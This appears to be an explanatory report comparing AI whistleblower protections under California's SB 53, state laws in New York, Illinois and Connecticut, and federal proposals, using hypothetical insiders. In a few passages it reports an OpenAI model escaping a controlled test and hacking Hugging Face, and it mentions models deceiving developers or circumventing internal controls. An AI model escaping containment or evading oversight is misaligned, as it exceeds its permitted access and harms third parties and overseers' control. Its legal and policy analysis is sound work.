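SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill, and in March 2025 it consisted of protections for AI developers' employees and a plan for a public computing cluster. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, the protections were meant for people with technical knowledge that regulators lacked. The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

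By July, after the experts' report, Wiener had added the duties on developers, and industry groups were asking for changes. The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, a week before the final votes. The whistleblower clauses in the enacted law differ from the March draft in several ways:

| | March 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Developers that trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing | Frontier developers |
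| Who can report a danger | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Size of the harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any attack that does this much harm | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| What else they can report | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any violation of the act |
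| Who must run an anonymous channel | All developers | Large frontier developers |

The final law is better for whistleblowers than earlier drafts in two ways. It halves the number of potential victims needed for a risk to count as catastrophic, and it protects reports of any violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The largest loss is that it covers fewer people. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts protected contractors, corporate officers and board members as well as employees, and that the September amendments replaced dozens of lines of the whistleblower section. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that red-teamers and auditors on contract would have no protection.

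The committee heard the bill again on 11 September. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill since July and allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

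It is unclear who asked for the narrower definition. The committee's staff wrote only that the changes as a whole were meant to address the opposition's concerns. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His spokesman confirmed that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". In 2024, Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047. In 2025, it supported SB 53 and listed the "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits. None of this proves that Anthropic requested the September change.

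Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly. Encode wanted to balance those fears against public safety.

### Three disclosures

An evaluator works on the safety team of a large frontier developer in San Francisco. The company promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risk before every release, but skips the test in the rush to launch a new model. The evaluator tells California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

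SB 53 protects an employee who assesses catastrophic risk for a developer and tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its framework promised. Her job makes her a covered employee on even the narrowest reading, skipping the test violates the act, and the attorney general is one of the recipients the act lists. If another team turns out to have run the test without telling her, she still has a case as long as her mistake was reasonable. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also protects her because she reported a violation of state law to a government agency, and its 90-day presumption of retaliation may help her if the company acted against her quickly.

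Her position depends heavily on what the framework says. Suppose it promises biological testing without giving a duration, and the company spends one week on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. She thinks this is far too short, but she might well lose. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take "reasonable care" in testing. If the company's transparency report called the tests thorough, she could argue that it misled the public, but the company would answer that it said so in good faith. She couldn't easily claim a specific danger, because her complaint is that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

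Suppose the person who discovers the skipped test is a self-employed biologist under contract to the company. She sends the attorney general the same documents, and the company cancels her contract. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill's coverage. Section 1102.5 doesn't either, since it covers only employees.

A contractor might still qualify for protection if she can show that she is legally an employee. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that she is free from its control and does work outside its usual business. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are employees. A biologist who spends two days a quarter on red-teaming and has six other clients probably could not.

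If an employee of an outside evaluation firm reported a risk, section 1102.5 would probably bar the firm from firing her for it. It wouldn't bar the developer from dropping the firm, though the EU's directive might, and her managers would know the firm could lose the contract.

SB 53 should make it harder for the company to sue the biologist for revealing its trade secrets, though she can still lose her income for reporting the skipped test. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials isn't limited to employees, but it covers only reports of suspected violations of law. Her report should now qualify, because the company broke a statute when it skipped the test.

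The third person is a software engineer who builds the company's billing system. While debugging it, he reads some customer conversations and becomes convinced that the model is helping people make a poison gas. He thinks an attack is likely and would kill about 20 people. As far as he knows, the company has followed its framework and made no false public statements. He warns the attorney general, and the company fires him.

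Neither law protects him. SB 53 lets only covered employees report a danger, and nothing in his job concerns safety incidents. Section 1102.5 covers him as an employee but requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, and he has no violation by the company to report. (If the conversations showed that a customer was actually planning a murder, he could report that crime, and section 1102.5 might well apply.)

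Even a transfer to the safety team might not help him, because 20 deaths are fewer than 50. But serious injuries also count towards the total, so a gas attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 40 would still qualify. He could also argue that 20 deaths was only the most likely outcome and that there was a material risk of far more. A careful lawyer would tell him to say so in his report, but an engineer who has just found a serious danger is unlikely to have spoken to a lawyer.

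### The dispute over the law's scope

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, criticised these clauses two weeks after Newsom signed them. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she argues that the restrictions on who can report, and about what, are unprecedented in whistleblower law and will make cases long and expensive. The San Francisco Public Press reached a similar view after comparing SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard. LawAI is more favourable, mainly because it gives weight to section 1102.5, but it shares many of the objections.

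Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk that has not hurt anyone, and any employee can report a missing transparency report or a broken promise in a framework. One of the most serious charges against the law, made by the San Francisco Public Press, is that it protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a mass-casualty event. The newsroom's reason is that, by its count, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury. This misreads the act, which uses critical safety incidents to define who is covered, not what they can report.

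Luskin similarly found it unclear what rights SB 53 leaves to employees outside its definition. The act provides fairly plainly that it does not limit those employees' rights to report violations under section 1102.5.

The criticism of the threshold is much stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict the amount of damage. That exaggerates the standard of proof, since a reasonable belief is enough, but the employee still needs reasonable grounds for thinking that the harm would pass a particular number. People who study AI risks rarely have such grounds. They may have good evidence that a model helps with a dangerous step in making a pathogen without knowing how many people the pathogen would infect. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports, and notes that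 New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold.

Business groups wanted the opposite change. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association complained, in a letter that the committee's analysis quotes, that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. Researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, they argued, so the law needed a clear line, which they thought illegality provided. They also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected reports of substantial dangers to public health, but it protects only reports of certain kinds of fraud. They were right, however, that "specific and substantial danger" leaves room for argument. Even the threshold of 50 people, for the reasons above, gives an employee little certainty before she reports.

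The best defence of the law's limits on who qualifies is that the people it covers are also the best informed, which LawAI accepts should lead to better reports. But the law also excludes people who would see important things, such as contractors whom developers hire for red-teaming. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets doesn't fully justify leaving them out. Protected reports go only to the authorities and to people inside the company, and they are exempt from public records requests, so a contractor with the same rights would have no more licence to leak to a competitor than an employee has now. The burden on the agencies that receive the reports would have been a more sensible concern, though nobody seems to have offered evidence that they would get too many.

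SB 53 protects reports of safety practices that break no law. California's health care law already protects staff who report unsafe patient care, whether or not it is illegal, but it doesn't cover AI workers, so the change still matters for them. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was, as far as he knew, the first law to protect such reports, and called it "a very bold new step". The Public Press corrected him by citing the health care law.

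Luskin and the San Francisco Public Press both object to the exclusion of lawful federal activity. Luskin cites the atomic tests in Nevada, which were legal but did lasting harm to people's health. The Public Press notes that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that July. An employee who feared that a lawful military use of her company's model would cause mass deaths could not rely on the danger clause. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

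Commentators also disagree about damages. Luskin points out that the act doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, as other whistleblower laws usually do. LawAI assumes that a whistleblower who sued would be entitled to damages. LawAI is probably right about an employee who reported a violation, since she can also rely on section 1102.5, and SB 53 provides that its remedies add to existing ones. An employee who reported only a danger has a less certain claim. Her best option may be to sue for wrongful dismissal, for which California courts can award both compensation and punitive damages. SB 53 would supply the statute on which such a claim must be based.

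The state's own penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls meagre for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum penalty for failing to publish a required document is 100 times as large.

A whistleblower might win on all of these points and still change nothing. If she reports a violation, the attorney general can sue. The law also protects her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, but LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such a report, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change course, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

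### Use since January 2026

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The true number may have been higher, since outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a company has used.

There seems to be no published court ruling on the whistleblower clauses so far, and no public record of a report to the attorney general under them. This is weak evidence about how often people use the clauses, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, internal reports stay inside the company, and Luskin notes that the act allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 is an obvious case to test against the clauses. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published that November,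 treats California as still having choices to make about how to implement SB 53.

An incident that summer showed how the definitions can leave an insider with little to report. OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, it does more than $1 billion in damage, or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee who learned of a similar break-in before the company disclosed it couldn't assume that the 15-day deadline applied. She would have to look for a breach of the framework, a misleading statement or a violation of another law, such as computer crime law.

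In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security, and to protect themselves better against models that circumvent internal controls. The proposals Engadget quotes don't mention whistleblowers. But if the legislature adopted the monitoring duty, a developer that failed to monitor its models would be breaking the law, and any of its employees could report that under section 1102.5.

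The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It doesn't require a review of who counts as a covered employee, and Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to revise the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymized information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This requirement doesn't cover reports that other employees make under section 1102.5.

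## Frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York, Illinois and Connecticut all modeled their laws on California's SB 53 but adopted different parts of it. New York adopted most of the safety duties on developers and none of the whistleblower clauses. Illinois adopted both and added annual audits. Connecticut adopted the whistleblower clauses but not the safety duties. All three kept SB 53's compute threshold and the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic.

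Workers in these states can also rely on older whistleblower statutes that cover every industry, and some of those protect AI workers better than the new clauses do.

### How New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower clause

An early draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed information about AI risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The penalty was up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

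The bill that the legislature passed on 12 June 2025 apparently no longer contained the clause. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, counts whistleblower protections among the obligations that SB 53 added and the June bill lacked. So the legislature seems to have cut the clause before Governor Kathy Hochul acted on the bill. The reason isn't clear, but the sponsors may have thought the clause unnecessary because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protected most of the same people.

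Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with "chapter amendments", changes that a New York governor agrees on with the legislature as a condition of signing. These brought the act close to SB 53. They dropped the June version's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 would also have imposed. They did not add SB 53's three sections on whistleblowers, and Gluck writes in a later version of the comparison that the signed act "does not address whistleblowers".

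The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. California allows 15 days. The Department of Financial Services will receive these reports and can also write rules under the act. If those rules specify what adequate testing involves, employees will be able to cite a standard that SB 53 doesn't provide. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

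### What section 740 supplies instead

New York widened section 740 in January 2022. It now protects employees, former employees and self-employed contractors who have no staff of their own, whatever their job. They can report a violation of law, or an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of victims or arise from a single incident.

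Workers can report to a supervisor or to a "public body", a term that includes regulators, prosecutors, courts and members of Congress, but not newspapers. Unlike SB 53, the law requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and won't act.

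Under Section 740, a worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. She can recover her job, lost pay and attorney's fees, plus punitive damages if the company acted maliciously. The burden of proof is less favourable to workers than California's, because the company has a defence if it acted on other grounds and doesn't have to show this by clear and convincing evidence. The law also has no clause voiding contracts that waive these rights, although a court might refuse to enforce such a contract.

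The RAISE Act makes section 740 more useful because any worker can report a violation of any duty in the act. If a large developer ignores its published framework in 2027, a New York employee who reports it will be reporting a violation of law and won't have to prove that she belongs to a safety team.

### The attorney general's portal

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert to AI workers. It sought "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity" at companies developing AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). It directed workers to a confidential portal that accepts anonymous complaints. The alert applied to any worker with inside knowledge and named no company, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development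 practices* (2026).

James cited laws already in force because the RAISE Act was still more than three months from taking effect. They included New York's SHIELD Act, which covers data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Hacking was topical because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face that summer. A law firm's note on Mondaq warned companies to expect complaints from contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and suggested that they check their internal reporting channels beforehand.

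An alert inviting disclosures can't prohibit retaliation, so someone who uses the portal still depends on section 740, including its requirement to tell a supervisor first. An engineer who reports anonymously to keep her employer from finding out will usually not have told her supervisor. If the company later identifies and fires her, she will have to show that one of the exceptions to that requirement applied. She may also struggle to prove that the company knew about her report, because she hid it.

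The alert covers reports of danger as well as illegality, but the laws it cites concern only illegal conduct. If an insider warned James that a model was dangerous, but its developer had followed every rule, her office could listen but might not be able to do much else.

James announced a new unit on 17 November to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical advice to the rest of her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit should help with complaints that only a specialist can assess, such as a claim that a developer tested the wrong version of a model. The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November.

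### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish and follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028.

The whistleblower clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53. It protects the same covered employees if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger. They can report to the same recipients as in California and to Illinois's emergency management agency, which receives the companies' incident reports. SB 53 does not include California's equivalent agency among its recipients.

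The Illinois act leaves out SB 53's remedies for retaliation. It has no rule on the burden of proof, creates no private right to sue, and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty. Taken alone, the anti-retaliation clause forbids a company from firing a tester for her report but sets no consequence for doing so.

In Illinois, a worker's remedy comes from the Illinois Whistleblower Act, a general statute that lets workers sue for their jobs and lost pay. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The act already covered most of what SB 315's whistleblower clause covers, for far more people and with no minimum number of deaths. The new clause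 mainly adds protections that apply before any dispute, such as annual notices, an anonymous internal channel at large developers, and a ban on contracts that prevent disclosure.

SB 315 also added one sentence to the Whistleblower Act that may be the law's most generous protection. It forbids employers to punish an employee who, in good faith, reveals or threatens to reveal a breach of the new AI act. Unlike the neighbouring provisions on violations and dangers, it doesn't list who must receive the report, so a court could read it to protect an employee who tells a newspaper that her company never published a required document. It also isn't limited to the developer's own employees, so it could stop an outside evaluation firm from firing someone who reported a client.

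The drafters of the Illinois act made at least one mistake. They meant to exempt covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30 instead of section 20, the whistleblower clause. Section 30 concerns the act's relation to other laws, and nobody makes reports under it. Other exemptions may keep a report from the public, but an employee in Illinois has less assurance of this than one in California.

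### Audits and insiders

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and reports any material departures from the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If it skips the audit, breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident within 72 hours, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

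Auditors and whistleblowers find different things. An auditor can go through a year of records that no single employee would see, but she mostly sees what the company has written down. For example, a developer's records might show that it ran biological tests before a release, while a tester knows that the team ran them before further training made the model more capable. The auditor could easily miss this unless the tester told her.

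SB 315 requires audits but doesn't include auditors among the people who can receive a protected report. A tester who reported a violation to an auditor could still rely on the sentence added to the Whistleblower Act, because it doesn't limit who can receive such a report. But if she wanted to warn of a danger that broke no rule, she would be safer going to the attorney general or the emergency agency.

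The required audit covers only the act's section on frameworks and related disclosures. The auditor must examine the company's internal controls but doesn't have to check whether the anonymous channel works or whether people who used it kept their jobs.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. A broader AI bill had failed the year before, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it for fear that it would hamper innovation. SB 5 instead "stitches together" narrower rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Most of its 74 pages cover subjects other than frontier AI, such as companion chatbots and AI in hiring.

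One section of Connecticut's law regulates how frontier developers treat their own staff, and has applied since 1 October 2026. It doesn't require developers to publish a framework, test a model or report an incident. By 1 January 2027, large developers must have an anonymous channel through which covered employees can report what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger. They must give employees who report "reasonable updates", whereas California and Illinois require monthly ones, and must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. All frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights.

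The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model helps with a weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight. The other states' laws also include a model that evades its developer's control. Connecticut's law can therefore cover an employee because her job is to prevent loss of control, yet not treat loss of control by itself as a danger she can report.

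The ban on retaliation has a worse problem. It forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract under which a supervisor "may discipline or retaliate against" a covered employee for reporting a danger. Read literally, this bans policies that allow retaliation but not retaliation itself, and few companies would write such a policy down. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the committee version more simply, as a ban on disciplining or penalizing employees for their reports. A court would probably prefer that reading, since the literal one makes the clause nearly useless, but a dismissed tester would first have to win that argument in court.

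The section also doesn't specify who can receive a report of danger. It mentions supervisors and colleagues with authority to investigate, which suggests that the drafters had internal reports in mind. For reports to the state, it refers to Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m. That statute protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a public body, and usually gives them only 90 days to sue. But SB 5 imposes no safety duties on frontier developers, so an employee would have to report a suspected violation of some other law to be protected.

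The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. (Illinois charges a large developer the same amount for each day it fails to file its registration form.) Only the attorney general can sue under the section. The court can also issue orders against the company, which might include giving an employee her job back.

CBIA, a Connecticut business association, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* to adding whistleblower rules for AI on top of existing employment law. The objection has some merit, because another Connecticut statute, section 31-51q, already lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech on matters of public concern. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that this can include warnings about threats to health and safety that an employee gives as part of her job. A tester might be better protected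 under that statute than under SB 5. But courts weigh such speech against the employer's interests, so she couldn't predict before speaking whether the statute would protect her.

### Utah's withdrawn bill

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tried to pass HB 286, a frontier AI bill. It would have required AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew the bill after the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed it, and he plans to introduce it again. The White House's opposition was part of a wider dispute over whether states should regulate frontier AI.

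### One company with offices in four states

A state's employment law normally protects the people who work there, so two colleagues who send the same warning can have different rights. The table shows how workers at a hypothetical large frontier developer with offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Stamford, Connecticut, would probably fare in 2028 after reporting to the attorney general of the state where they work. The billing engineer and the biologist are the two workers from the earlier examples whom California law did not protect.

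| Report | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework | Protected | Protected if she told a supervisor first | Protected | Doubtful |
| A safety tester warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Protected if she told a supervisor first | Protected | Unclear |
| A billing engineer warns of a lawful danger that could kill about 20 people | Not protected | Probably protected if he told a supervisor first | Probably protected | Possibly, under the free speech statute |
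| A self-employed biologist reports the skipped test | Not protected | Protected if she told a supervisor first | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's flawed law the "high-water mark" among the states. That may be right for the safety tester, who gets the most favourable burden of proof there and can go straight to the attorney general. But the engineer would be better off in New York or Chicago, and the biologist in New York, even though New York is the only one of the four states without an AI whistleblower clause.

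The company's duties also differ by state, which affects what its employees can report. California gives it 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. If the company has told nobody four days after an incident, it has probably missed the New York and Illinois deadlines but not California's. An employee in Chicago could report the missed deadline as a violation of Illinois law, but a colleague in San Francisco would have to persuade a court that section 1102.5 covers violations of another state's statute.

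Employees' protection can also depend on which state they contact. James's alert doesn't limit her portal to people who work in New York, so a tester in San Francisco might use it to warn of a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law. SB 53 protects such a warning if it goes to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but not if it goes to New York's attorney general.

Remote work can make it unclear whether an employee is protected. Connecticut's section applies to any frontier developer doing business in the state and doesn't require the employee to work there, but courts generally presume that a state's employment law doesn't apply outside the state. Texas has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees, so a tester who works from home in Austin might have none of the protections in the table, even if her manager and all her colleagues are in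 San Francisco.

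## Proposals in the US Congress

A federal whistleblower law could protect AI workers in every state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against people who report AI dangers, without regulating how companies build their models. The FRONTIER Act would regulate model development in detail. An earlier draft protected whistleblowers, but the version introduced in July 2026 does not. It would also override some state requirements that employees can now report companies for breaking. Neither bill had become law by 1 December 2026.

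### What workers could report under Grassley's bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. Two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, joined him. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. The bill would protect a report even if nothing had been stolen and the worker didn't predict any deaths. If an engineer found that her company kept unreleased model weights on a poorly protected server, she would be protected for reporting that alone.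 Under SB 53, she would need to report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of that act, such as a broken promise in the company's framework.

The bill defines an AI violation as either any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider the second part the bill's most important feature, because many of the worst risks from frontier models involve no breach of law. They also prefer it to SB 53's much higher threshold.

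However, the bill protects workers who report a failure to respond to a danger, so reporting the danger alone may not be enough. Suppose the billing engineer finds that a model is helping people make a poison gas. His job wouldn't matter under this bill, and 20 likely deaths would surely be a substantial danger. But if he called the attorney general before anyone else at the company knew about the conversations, the company could argue that it hadn't yet failed to respond. It could make the same argument about his first warning to his own manager. A court would probably look for a way to protect him, since the bill expressly covers reports to supervisors, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

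The tester who thought one week was too little time to test GPT-4o would still struggle to win a case under the bill, because it sets no standard for testing and her employer would deny that she had identified any specific danger.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill has no compute or revenue threshold. It would cover a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply and a hospital that only used AI. A radiographer who believed that her hospital was ignoring tumours missed by a diagnostic tool could report it under the bill. The definition of AI excludes only common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. This broad coverage avoids Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models, but many employers with no connection to frontier AI would have a new law to learn.

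The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The self-employed biologist whom California law leaves out would have a claim if a developer cancelled her contract for reporting a skipped test, as long as the skipped test fit one of the bill's definitions. An unpaid adviser might not be covered, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. The bill would bar an outside evaluation firm from firing an employee for reporting one of its clients, but it doesn't clearly stop the client from dropping the firm.

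Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill doesn't limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal agencies, so a report to New York's attorney general would probably count. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

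The bill also protects only a "lawful act", which might cause trouble for someone who hands over confidential documents. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials when reporting a suspected violation of law. The bill's definition of "violation" includes a poor response to a serious danger, but the bill doesn't make that response illegal, so the immunity might not cover documents about it. A cautious employee might therefore describe the danger to an official but withhold the company's test results, which would be far more useful.

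### Deadlines, remedies and waivers

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedures that apply to airline workers. The burden of proof would be the same as in the trucking law. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith.

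Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit for a claim as six years, which could badly mislead a worker. The six years apply to the lawsuit, and she can't sue until she has complained to the Labor Department. The airline procedure gives her only 90 days to do that, and the bill doesn't extend the deadline. The drafters seem to have taken the six-year limit from Dodd-Frank, which lets workers go straight to court, and combined it with a procedure that requires a complaint to the department first.

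A worker who won a retaliation case under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation, and her legal costs. The bill also bans retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", so a company couldn't punish a former employee for reporting by excluding her from a share sale. It is less clear whether the doubling, which applies to "back pay", would cover equity. If staff receive most of their income as shares, a narrow reading of "back pay" would leave out most of what a dismissed researcher loses, though she might recover the shares' value, without doubling, as compensation.

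No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force a worker into private arbitration before she sought relief. On this point the bill is stronger than SB 53, which permits agreements to arbitrate. However, the bill doesn't forbid companies from putting unlawful restrictions in their contracts. An employee who never consulted a lawyer might believe such a clause and stay silent. The bill also wouldn't have protected Kokotajlo when he refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI, because refusing to sign a contract isn't a report.

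Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest federal proposal but want Congress to improve it before passing it. They argue that whistleblower laws work when lawmakers design them around how a particular industry keeps its insiders quiet, and that Congress can fill the remaining gaps with tools it has used in other federal laws. Financial regulation, their main comparison, has at least two tools that the bill lacks. The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of its contracts, and it gives awards to whistleblowers.

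Awards would be hard to add to this bill alone, because it creates neither penalties to fund them nor an agency with power over dangerous models. Legal 500 notes that AI workers who expose fraud against the government can already earn a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. An insider might qualify if a developer sold a model to the Defense Department with a false account of its safety tests, but not if the developer had been honest and the model was merely dangerous.

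### Support without a vote

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Within weeks, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. The Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy also endorsed it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from speaking to the government, including Congress.

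The 2025 bill had support from advocates and both parties but did not reach a vote. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that bill every year, so legislators often attach other measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them.

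In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed. Even a widely supported bill can fail this way, so the result is little indication of how a vote would have gone.

The defence bill was still open at the start of December, and members of both parties were trying to attach restrictions on chip exports to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia had added momentum to that effort.

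### The campaign against state AI laws

Grassley's bill leaves state law in place. Most other federal AI proposals involve preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has debated preemption since 2025.

Supporters of preemption first tried to block state AI laws without creating federal rules to replace them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

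The order drew objections from both parties. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states", and that Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. DeSantis was right that an order can't repeal a state statute. The administration can sue a state or withhold money from it, but only Congress or a court can override its law.

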